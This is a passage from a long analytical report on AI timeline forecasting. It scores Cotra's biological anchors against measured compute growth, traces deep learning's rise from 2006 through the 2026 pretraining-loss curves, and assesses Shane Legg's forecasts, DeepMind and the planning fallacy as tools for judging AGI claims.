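| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

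She reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors most of the weight in her forecast. They assume a network that performs about as many operations as a brain while handling the same amount of information. The scaling laws of the time determine how many training examples a network of that size needs. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to find out whether a change has made the network better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, whereas one that learns to run a company might get none for months. Each example takes more computing power when the horizon is longer, and Cotra considered the right horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

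For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that on average each did as much computing as a nematode worm. The resulting estimate is so large that it mainly serves as an upper limit.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. From all this she calculated an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

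Cotra treated training one enormous model as a brute-force method, so the date it became affordable was a soft upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive by any method. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a similar view in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. This is a sensible use of such a rough calculation, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because an early arrival would not contradict an upper limit.

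Other forecasters did not replace their intuition with the calculation. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters estimated some of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that using their estimates in the model gave about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked for the probability directly, the superforecasters gave a median answer of 3.75 percent.

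### Scoring the inputs

The forecast date cannot be judged yet, because half of the probability lies after 2052. The LEAP experts' median for AGI is close to that year, while Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040 in 2022. The growth rates can already be checked. John Crox compared them with Epoch AI's measurements in 2025, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the results in 2026.

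According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model and a later version of it had assumed that effective compute, which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If a transformative model needs 10³⁵, close to the medium-horizon anchor, the supply has to grow by twelve powers of ten:

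12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the dates are about 2042 and 2032.

The 3.6 may overstate the annual growth Cotra assumed. Her assumptions for the years after 2025, as Epoch AI lists them, multiply to about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the twelve powers of ten take 31 years and end around 2051, much closer to her published median. Astral Codex Ten also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of computing power excluding better algorithms, so the assumed and measured rates are easy to confuse. In either case, actual growth was much faster than she had assumed.

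Cotra was fairly close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She made a smaller error by not accounting for longer training runs. Her main mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year. They became about 200 percent more efficient each year, tripling what a given amount of computation could achieve.

Most of Cotra's evidence on algorithmic progress came from a study of image recognition, which measured how much computation it took to retrain each of six leading networks released between 2012 and 2019 to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The requirement halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can improve directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, while nobody could yet test a transformative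 model. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between tasks. By the late 2010s, researchers had already made most of the possible gains on the easy task of matching AlexNet, while the most advanced AI still had much more room to improve.

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger nostalgebraist noted at the time that a model that looked elaborate could depend on one or two numbers. He mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, which has caused little error so far. But he also noted that the algorithm forecast relied on a single paper about image recognition, and that forecast turned out to be the weak number. The anchors, which attracted most of the ridicule, mattered less. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the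 predicted date by less than two years. Changing only the algorithm figure from 30 to 200 percent moves the date about nine years earlier.

Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, objected that Cotra had used single values for uncertain growth rates. Using ranges would have widened the forecast and shown which rate affected it most. With single values, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

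Tom Davidson published a new version of the model in 2023 that allowed AI to speed up AI research. Its median forecast was 2043, compared with 2053 without this effect. According to an abstract from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them would take 10,000 times more effective compute, but only about three years. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. Because this is a new forecast made with five more years of data, its accuracy cannot count as evidence for the original.

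### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency may improve even faster than threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in computing power, effective compute would grow almost 22-fold a year, and the twelve powers of ten would take nine years.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the company published in December 2026, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimated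 the compute probably underestimated how much the algorithms contributed. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

At these rates, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would count as about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020 terms if algorithms improved threefold a year, and about 5 × 10³⁰ if they improved sixfold. Either way, it would have passed Cotra's lifetime anchor but not the short-horizon one. This roughly fits the models of 2026, which are very capable but cannot do everything that people do. However, the two results differ by a factor of about 60, and both depend on the rate of algorithmic improvement, which researchers have to infer from the performance of models. As algorithms contribute more of the progress, forecasts from computing power rely less on things people can count directly, such as chips and money.

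### Whether a calculation can date a discovery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written the Singularity Institute's theory of general intelligence, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. AI would also probably depend on new methods that do not fit on a smooth curve of improving algorithms. People could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could by 1920, and nobody could have predicted when they would learn how by estimating the energy a bird uses.

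Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He thought that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he complained that Open Philanthropy had let a badly founded median estimate of 30 years guide its grants. A commenter defended the method as "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches", but called its assumption that human technology lags behind nature by a similar amount in different fields weak. The support for this assumption was an eight-page document, and the commenter wanted the comparison repeated with more technologies and at earlier dates.

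Cotra's framework has held up better since 2020 than Yudkowsky expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and progress has mostly followed smooth trends. The main exception came around 2024, when companies began using more computation for each answer and the length of the tasks that AI could complete grew faster. Yudkowsky was right that AI would progress faster than the 2050s median implied, but so far this has been because deep learning improved quickly, not because something replaced it.

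His objection is still logically correct, and it applies more strongly to Moravec than to Cotra. By 2020 researchers had a method that kept improving as they gave it more computation, so she only had to estimate how much more it would need. In 1998 nobody had shown that any method would keep improving this way up to human level. Moravec's hardware could have arrived on time with no suitable software to run on it. This happened to Markram, whose brain simulation remained out of reach even after supercomputers passed the speed he had asked for.

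### Why these forecasts did better than the project plans

The calculations were forecasts about the whole field, so they did not depend on any one team's design. They only required somebody to find a way to turn more computing power into more intelligence. Computing power kept growing whichever AI project failed, because it came from a large industry that also sold chips for games and scientific work. Forecasters could also measure that growth every year, whereas Goertzel had no good way to measure how much of a mind 40 percent of his design amounted to.

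Moravec's figure would have been a useful check on the companies of the 2000s. Voss's prototype ran on one 2 GHz computer. At one instruction per clock cycle, that is 2,000 MIPS, or 1/50,000 of what Moravec thought a human mind needed. Even if the power of such computers had doubled every year from 2002, they would not have reached Moravec's figure until about 2018, but Voss's company projected AGI by 2011 at the latest. Voss could have defended his date by arguing that a good design needs far less computation than a brain, but he had no evidence for this at anything near human level.

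An investor could not have used the same check to choose which project to fund instead, because Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second applies equally to Goertzel's network of concepts, Hawkins's model of the cortex and a deep neural network. Moravec did predict roughly which abilities would arrive first. He compared human skills to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with chess and theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Machines did learn to prove difficult theorems before they could do housework, the reverse of the order in OpenCog's roadmap. But Moravec based this prediction on evolution having had much longer to perfect movement than mathematics, not on the number of operations a brain performs.

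Cotra could be more specific because her calculation assumed that developers would train one very large model, an approach that was already producing results by 2020. But her numbers apply equally to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or any other company with enough money and chips.

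## How deep learning succeeded, and who had reason to expect it

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra tried to estimate when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. A forecaster in 2005 also needed to know which method would make good use of that power, and hardly anybody would have picked neural networks. Over the next fifteen years, deep learning went from a marginal approach in AI to the dominant one. An outsider who followed the field closely could have predicted some of this, but how much depends on the year in which they made the prediction.

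### Handwritten digits in 2006

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, which offered a way to stop the training of large networks from getting stuck. They trained the network one layer at a time. The first layer learned to reproduce patterns in unlabelled images, the second learned patterns in the first layer's output, and so on. They then used labelled examples to adjust the whole network, which started this stage with useful weights instead of random ones.

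They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network misread 1.25 percent of the 10,000 test images. A support vector machine, the kind of program most researchers preferred at the time, misread 1.4 percent, or 15 more images. Networks designed for images did better. A Microsoft group had reached 0.4 percent with one in 2003, but a support vector machine adapted to images had already reached 0.56 percent.

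An attentive outsider between 2005 and 2008 could therefore have known that neural networks read cheques and were at least as good as the alternatives on small, simple images. The best systems for photographs of ordinary objects still relied on hand-designed features. No published result showed that networks would gain far more than other methods from extra data and faster computers. In later lectures, Hinton explained that networks had disappointed in the 1980s and 1990s partly because the labelled data sets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. He could give those figures only after somebody had built a network that worked.

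A few researchers still believed in neural networks, among them Hinton in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal, Yann LeCun in New York and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. They had working digit readers and a general argument that the brain is a network that learns, so some artificial network should be able to learn too. The argument is good, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen. Even Hinton, the best known of them, had not expected such fast progress. He told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer.

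### Graphics chips and the ImageNet result of 2012

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips, made for video games, do quickly. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a graphics chip could train a large network of Hinton's type up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a 70-fold gain equals about nine years of progress. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group used a graphics chip to train a large but otherwise old-fashioned network on MNIST, and reduced the error rate to 0.35 percent without the layer-by-layer method of 2006.

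Larger networks also needed more examples. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's group released ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs from the web. The group had paid people online to check what each photograph showed. The annual competition based on ImageNet began in 2010. Each entry learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses at the category of each new photograph. An entry's error rate was the share of new photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

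| Year | Winner's error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Features designed by hand |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Features designed by hand |
| 2012 | 15.3% | Deep network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Deep network |

The second-best team in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2 percent, about the same as the previous year's winner. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet and trained it for five or six days on two consumer gaming graphics cards. It had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeCun's 1998 digit reader, but a similar basic design. It did not use the layer-by-layer training that had revived interest in neural networks, so anyone who backed neural networks in 2006 because of that technique would have been right, but partly for the wrong reason.

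By the end of 2012 an outsider could have known that neural networks led a public test by a wide margin, and that they had got there mainly by applying old ideas with more data and computing power. Neural networks had also improved speech recognition. In 2011 a Microsoft group reported that a deep network had reduced the share of misrecognised words in telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. Some buyers acted on these results quickly, and in 2013 Google bought the three-person company that Hinton had formed with Krizhevsky and Sutskever. But recognising objects and words is still narrow AI, and an outsider could not have told from these results that the same method would learn to write programs or prove theorems.

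### The transformer and the scaling laws

Most language networks before 2017 read a text one word after another, which made poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a training text in parallel. For each pair of words it calculates how much information from word j should go into its representation of word i:

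aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes for words i and j, and the weights aᵢⱼ for each word i add up to 1. In the sentence about a committee that refused a parade permit "because they feared violence", a trained network can give "committee" a large weight when it processes "they". The network learns how to compute q and k from examples, without anyone writing a rule for this. The first transformers translated between languages better than earlier systems and took less computation to train.

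In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported that the errors of neural networks in translation, speech and image recognition fell along smooth curves as the training data grew. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose lead author was Jared Kaplan, later of Anthropic, extended this to model size and computing power for transformers. When the team chose the model size well for each budget, the error followed

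L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ a constant. This is the scaling law introduced at the start of the report, with the floor E set to zero. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89,

a reduction of about 11 percent. The error here measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. If it starts at 3.0, it falls to about 2.67, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct next piece rises from about 5 to about 7 percent. The gain is small for a tenfold increase in cost, but the same formula held across more than seven powers of ten, so a company could estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it.

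The formula needed correction within two years. Kaplan's team had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They also estimated a level below which the error would not fall.

By 2020, an outsider could expect further progress without having faith in neural networks, because the improvement had been measured and the money to continue was available. It was harder to predict what the improved models would be able to do. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year with 175 billion weights, added three-digit numbers correctly about 80 percent of the time, while a version with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10 percent right. The error curve showed nothing unusual between these two sizes. Informed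 people could therefore still disagree about what to expect, and Goertzel still thought deep learning would stall soon.

### The error curve in November 2026

Companies kept their later curves secret until Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most modern AI techniques draw on abilities that come from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. The designers of the 2000s cognitive architectures had expected the opposite.

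The record covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute the error, which researchers call the loss or log-perplexity. Give the model "I really like", look up the probability p it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate", and take −ln p. The loss is the average over all n words, or pieces of words, in the test text:

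L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own computer code as the test text and kept it out of the training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and roughly measures how many words the model is choosing between, went from improving by about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent. If effective compute grew steadily, the scaling law would suggest a slowdown, because each further tenfold increase reduces the error by less.

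The cause of the acceleration is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, on computers that were by then much more powerful. If so, part of the recent speed is catching up and will not last. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

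There are also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. The sample consists of code, so training on more code could lower this loss more than it improves the model elsewhere. The overall decline is more secure than the sudden bend. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve, in which loss also falls over time. But the OpenAI chart plots loss against dates, not training compute, so it can't be used to test whether the formula of 2020 still holds.

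Anyone who watched only this loss curve would have badly underestimated progress from 2023 to 2025. GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, but GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the progress came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for results such as correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives their scores on a measure of general capability as 127 and 149. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about 52 percent as fast as the best models' capability, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, pretraining loss does not capture around half of their progress.

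Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a fair description of the forecasts since 2020. Researchers could predict the next model's loss fairly well, but they had to train the model to find out what it could do.

### Why so few people expected it

The essayist Gwern Branwen, who followed AI as an outsider, was among those who dismissed neural networks in the 2000s and later changed their minds. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern asks which graph a sensible person should have believed in the 1990s, and cannot name one. Gwern's explanation is that weak results and low funding reinforced each other. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get the best results by building their own knowledge into a program. A general method that has to learn everything from data looks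 worst then, so it attracts little money, and nobody can afford the many failed experiments needed to find the techniques that make it work. Its record then looks even worse, and anyone who promises that it will succeed on future computers appears to be making excuses.

Researchers escape the trap when computers become cheap enough for someone with almost no funding to run the experiments. By then the hardware is already good enough for large gains, so progress looks sudden. Gwern thinks that if researchers had known the right techniques from the start, they would have seen gradual improvement from the 1980s onwards. He doubts that any single earlier discovery would have changed much. Even if somebody had invented the standard training algorithm in the 1950s, no computer could have trained a useful network with it.

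Gwern's account fits the events of 2006 to 2012 well, since AlexNet ran on gaming hardware and used mostly old ideas. It is less convincing as a claim that the trap was unavoidable, because nobody can test what a larger budget would have achieved in the 1980s. Neural networks also produced more evidence before 2012 than the account suggests, including the cheque readers and the results on MNIST. Supporters of an unsuccessful method could tell a similar story, as Goertzel did about OpenCog. The trap is a reason not to treat weak early results as proof that a method is hopeless, but it doesn't help predict which methods with weak results will succeed.

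Yudkowsky was more openly sceptical. In blog posts of 2007 and 2008 he mocked people outside the field who presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea, although they had been around for decades without producing general intelligence. He wrote that he was "no fan of neurons". His main argument was that a network could share one property with the brain, such as having many connected units, without sharing any others. Such a network could just as well be compared to an earthworm's brain, he argued, so its builder had no reason to expect intelligence to emerge from it.

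The argument is sound, but neural networks could succeed without resembling brains if they kept improving with more training, and he gave little weight to that possibility. He never denied that networks could do useful work. In one of the same posts, he praised a robot controlled by about twenty artificial neurons, whose builders understood each neuron's equation. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he called neural networks a technique that had slowly grown in power, but objected that users could not see how the networks reached decisions.

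Yudkowsky later accepted that he had been wrong about the timing. His defenders say that his main objection was always about safety, and that he was right that the networks of 2007 could not have become today's systems without further inventions. The safety objection has held up, because researchers still cannot explain in detail how large networks produce their answers. The second defence is weaker, because hardly anyone claimed in 2007 that the existing networks were nearly intelligent. The disagreement was over which line of research had a future, and in his posts he steered readers away from the one that succeeded.

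### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg's forecast came closer than almost anyone's. He had worked on Goertzel's Webmind team, then wrote a doctoral thesis on machine intelligence under Marcus Hutter. From 1999 he predicted roughly human-level AGI for 2025. In December 2009, as a researcher at University College London, he expressed the forecast as probabilities in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg 2009). He gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the mean, and a 90 percent probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

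He gave three reasons. The fastest supercomputers had been improving exponentially for fifty years, and he expected them to continue. Graphics cards had recently made training deep belief networks, the type in Hinton's 2006 paper, about 100 times faster. And neuroscientists told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. He thought the cortex would be much harder to understand, and guessed that computer scientists would find a substitute for it within ten years, from deep belief networks or one of several similar methods. Because he wrote the reasons down, readers can check them separately from the date.

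| Forecast | Made | Expected | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer reaches about 10¹⁸ FLOPS | 2009 | 2020 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, above 10¹⁸ in 2022 |
| Research on the cortex contributes little to AGI | 2009 | At least until 2014 | Correct |
| Learned models that could fill the role of the cortex | 2009 | By 2019 | Powerful models of text by 2019, but from the transformer, which was not on his list |
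| "Proto-AGI" with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language | 2011 | By the end of 2019 | Mostly reached in 2022 by DeepMind's Gato, which did not process sound |
| Roughly human-level AGI | 2009 | Average 2028 | Open |

Legg was nearly right about hardware and right that learned models would replace a detailed theory of the cortex. He was wrong that a shortage of computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". Training GPT-3 required about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2009 more than five years. Neuroscience has also mattered less than he expected, since language models owe little to research on how the brain learns from rewards. His reasons were a mixture of good and bad, and his forecast was good mainly because he relied on the same computing trend as Moravec.

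At the end of 2011 he also left his forecast unchanged, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened, while other people moved their dates. But his answers were not perfectly consistent. Earlier that year he had told Alexander Kruel that he gave a 10 percent chance to human-level AI by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. His 2009 range implies at least a 90 percent chance by 2036, so his answer to Kruel allowed for a much longer delay.

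According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg now separates minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is probably the closer match to the "roughly human level" of 2009. However, AI has already produced major mathematical results, which fit his description of full AGI, while nobody has shown that it can do everything ordinary people do. In 2009 Legg predicted that sceptics would deny AGI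 had arrived when it did, and an agreed test would make it much easier to tell whether they were wrong.

Dozens of people published dates for human-level AI, and some were bound to look good later, so Legg's success does not prove that he had unusual foresight. His record is more impressive than a lucky guess because several of his intermediate forecasts came true or nearly did. But it is one person's record, and his main forecast has not yet resolved.

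### DeepMind

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. It looked like the ventures that had failed. It was a small company with no product, its stated aim was general intelligence, and one of its founders came from Webmind. An early investor, Peter Thiel, also gave money to the Singularity Institute. Anyone who dismissed every company promising AGI because Novamente and Adaptive A.I. had failed would have dismissed DeepMind too.

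In 2013 DeepMind presented a network that learned to play seven Atari video games from the images on the screen and the score. Google bought the company in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. By 2015 the program had played 49 games, and in 29 of them it reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's score. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional at the board game Go, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Gwern recalls that just before these matches, people thought a program might beat a professional in a few years and the world champion in perhaps a decade. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

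Some of DeepMind's differences from the earlier companies were visible before its sale to Google. It tested its Atari program in a way that other researchers could repeat, with human scores for comparison, and used the same learning method for every game. Voss had planned a similar test of generality in 2002. Legg had said in his interview with Kruel that he would think human-level AI was getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding from one game to another. The Atari program achieved a version of the first part but not the second, because it had to learn each game from the beginning.

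An investor in 2010 had much less evidence. Before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg had criticised the Singularity Institute's plan as a bet on a single horse, and proposed an organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. An investor could have seen this flexibility as an advantage over a fixed design such as OpenCog's, but could not have known that it would work.

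DeepMind shows that an AGI start-up can achieve something important, although it had not built AGI by 2026. Much of its early neuroscience-inspired research did not lead to the systems that now dominate. Other groups introduced the transformer and first scaled up language models, and DeepMind adopted the approach later. Its success owed a great deal to Google's money.

### The believers had been wrong before

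Neural networks have a longer record of failed promises than most of the projects of the 2000s. In July 1958 the New York Times reported on the perceptron, a simple network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed with money from the US Navy. The Navy expected to need about a year and $100,000 to finish a machine that could read and write, and thought later versions would eventually walk, talk and be conscious. The first perceptron machine learned to recognise simple shapes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such single-layer networks could not learn some very simple tasks. A better training algorithm revived interest in 1986, but it had faded again by the late 1990s.

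Suppose somebody had predicted every year from 1958 to 2011 that a neural network would win a major public contest by a wide margin within ten years. If AlexNet's win in 2012 counts as the first, the 44 predictions up to 2001 would have been wrong and the ten from 2002 onwards right, a success rate of 19 percent. The argument for each prediction would have been much the same one about the brain. An outsider who had heard it for decades had good reason to discount the prediction in 2005, even though it was right by then.

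Persistence was not a useful sign either. Lenat, Hawkins and Goertzel also held on to their ideas for decades, and in 2005 each could have said that faster computers or more money would prove him right. People now remember Hinton's persistence as foresight because his method succeeded. The evidence that distinguished neural networks from the other unfashionable methods came in 2012, from a public test in which all entrants classified the same photographs. An investor who ignored the field until then would still have had ten years before ChatGPT was released.

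## Testing forecasting rules against the record

People suggest several rules for judging claims about AI, such as waiting for a clear win in a public test, checking how similar projects turned out, discounting claims from founders who need money, and following the majority of experts. Nearly all of these rules would have led an outsider to doubt Novamente and Blue Brain. But rejecting every project would also have avoided every failure, so a useful rule must not exclude the projects that succeeded.

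### The planning fallacy

The best-studied of these rules comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have missed many earlier deadlines, a mistake they named the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but people often make the same mistake when it costs them money. Kahneman and Tversky mainly blamed people's habit of planning from the details of their own project and ignoring how long similar projects took. Builders, for example, finish on time only if they have no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high.

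Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past cases, finds out how they turned out, and makes an estimate for the new case. The forecaster then judges how well such estimates have predicted results before, and moves the new one towards the class average:

corrected estimate = A + r(E − A)

Here A is the class average, E is the forecaster's own estimate, and r ranges from 0, if such estimates have been worthless, to 1, if they have been perfect. If similar projects took eight years on average, the forecaster expects two, and r is 0.25, the corrected estimate is 6.5 years.

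Kahneman learned this while working on a school curriculum in Israel. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg retells the story in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The team expected to need another 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked their most experienced colleague about similar teams. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum. Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a practical method, reference class forecasting, which the British government adopted for large transport projects in 2004.

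*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured the effect in 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis. On average the students expected to need 33.9 more days and took 55.5. Fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. But students who predicted longer times tended to take longer (r = 0.77), so even optimistic forecasts were informative. In later experiments people blamed their past delays on unusual outside events, much as Goertzel blamed a lack of money. Observers overestimated how long other people would take, so an outsider who dismisses a founder's date may be biased too.

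The method is hard to apply to AGI. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions are "essentially unique", such as when researchers will find an effective cure for leukaemia. The curriculum expert at least knew how long the successful teams had taken, but none of the AGI projects of the 2000s has finished, so their record gives no average time to completion. It shows only that AGI takes longer than the projects have lasted so far.

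As a partial solution, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing overruns as percentages, because very different projects may overrun for similar reasons. The students took 1.64 times as long as they expected. Multiplying Voss's three to six years by 1.64 gives about five to ten years, or 2015 at the latest, which was still wrong.

### How often very large projects deliver

Flyvbjerg has collected results from more than 16,000 projects, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023). In a summary of the book, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also deliver the expected benefits. So only about 6 percent of the projects that met their budget and deadline also delivered the expected benefits.

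An older and harsher figure comes from Flyvbjerg (2014), who estimated in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* that about one megaproject in ten meets its budget, one in ten its schedule and one in ten its promised benefits. He multiplied the three to get one in a thousand. This assumes that the three results are independent, but late projects usually cost more too. *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025) repeats both this figure and the newer one, which is five times as high. The newer figure is the better guide because it counts projects that met all three targets.

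The one-in-200 figure doesn't measure how often large projects achieve something useful. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) found that, in a smaller set of 2,062 projects, dams cost 96 percent more than planned on average and roads 24 percent more, while new railways delivered about a third less benefit than forecast. People still use these dams, roads and railways. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) cites critics who want to judge such projects over a much longer period and by their value to more groups of people. By that standard, the Human Brain Project's atlas and software count in its favour, though its founder's forecast was still wrong.

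The Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion, followed a pattern that Flyvbjerg had described a few months before neuroscientists protested against the project. In that pattern, a megaproject starts from an unrealistic plan and breaks down, and its managers then reorganise it and deliver some version of the original with "a semblance of success". The Human Brain Project replaced its leadership in 2015 and later declared success against an easier goal.

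However, construction projects are too optimistic a comparison for brain simulation, because engineers know how to build a dam, while nobody knew how to measure the connections in a human brain. In Flyvbjerg's early results, the average delay for dams was 45 percent, so a dam planned for ten years would take fourteen and a half. The same correction would move Markram's date for a simulated human brain from 2019 to about the start of 2024, when nobody was close to building one.

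Flyvbjerg's own example of the Apollo programme fits this distinction. Nobody had put people on the Moon before, so a base rate of earlier Moon landings would have been useless. But NASA's leaders refused to treat the programme as exceptional, because they believed the basic knowledge and technology already existed. A list of the steps that nobody knew how to do would have been short.

### Eight rules and seven cases

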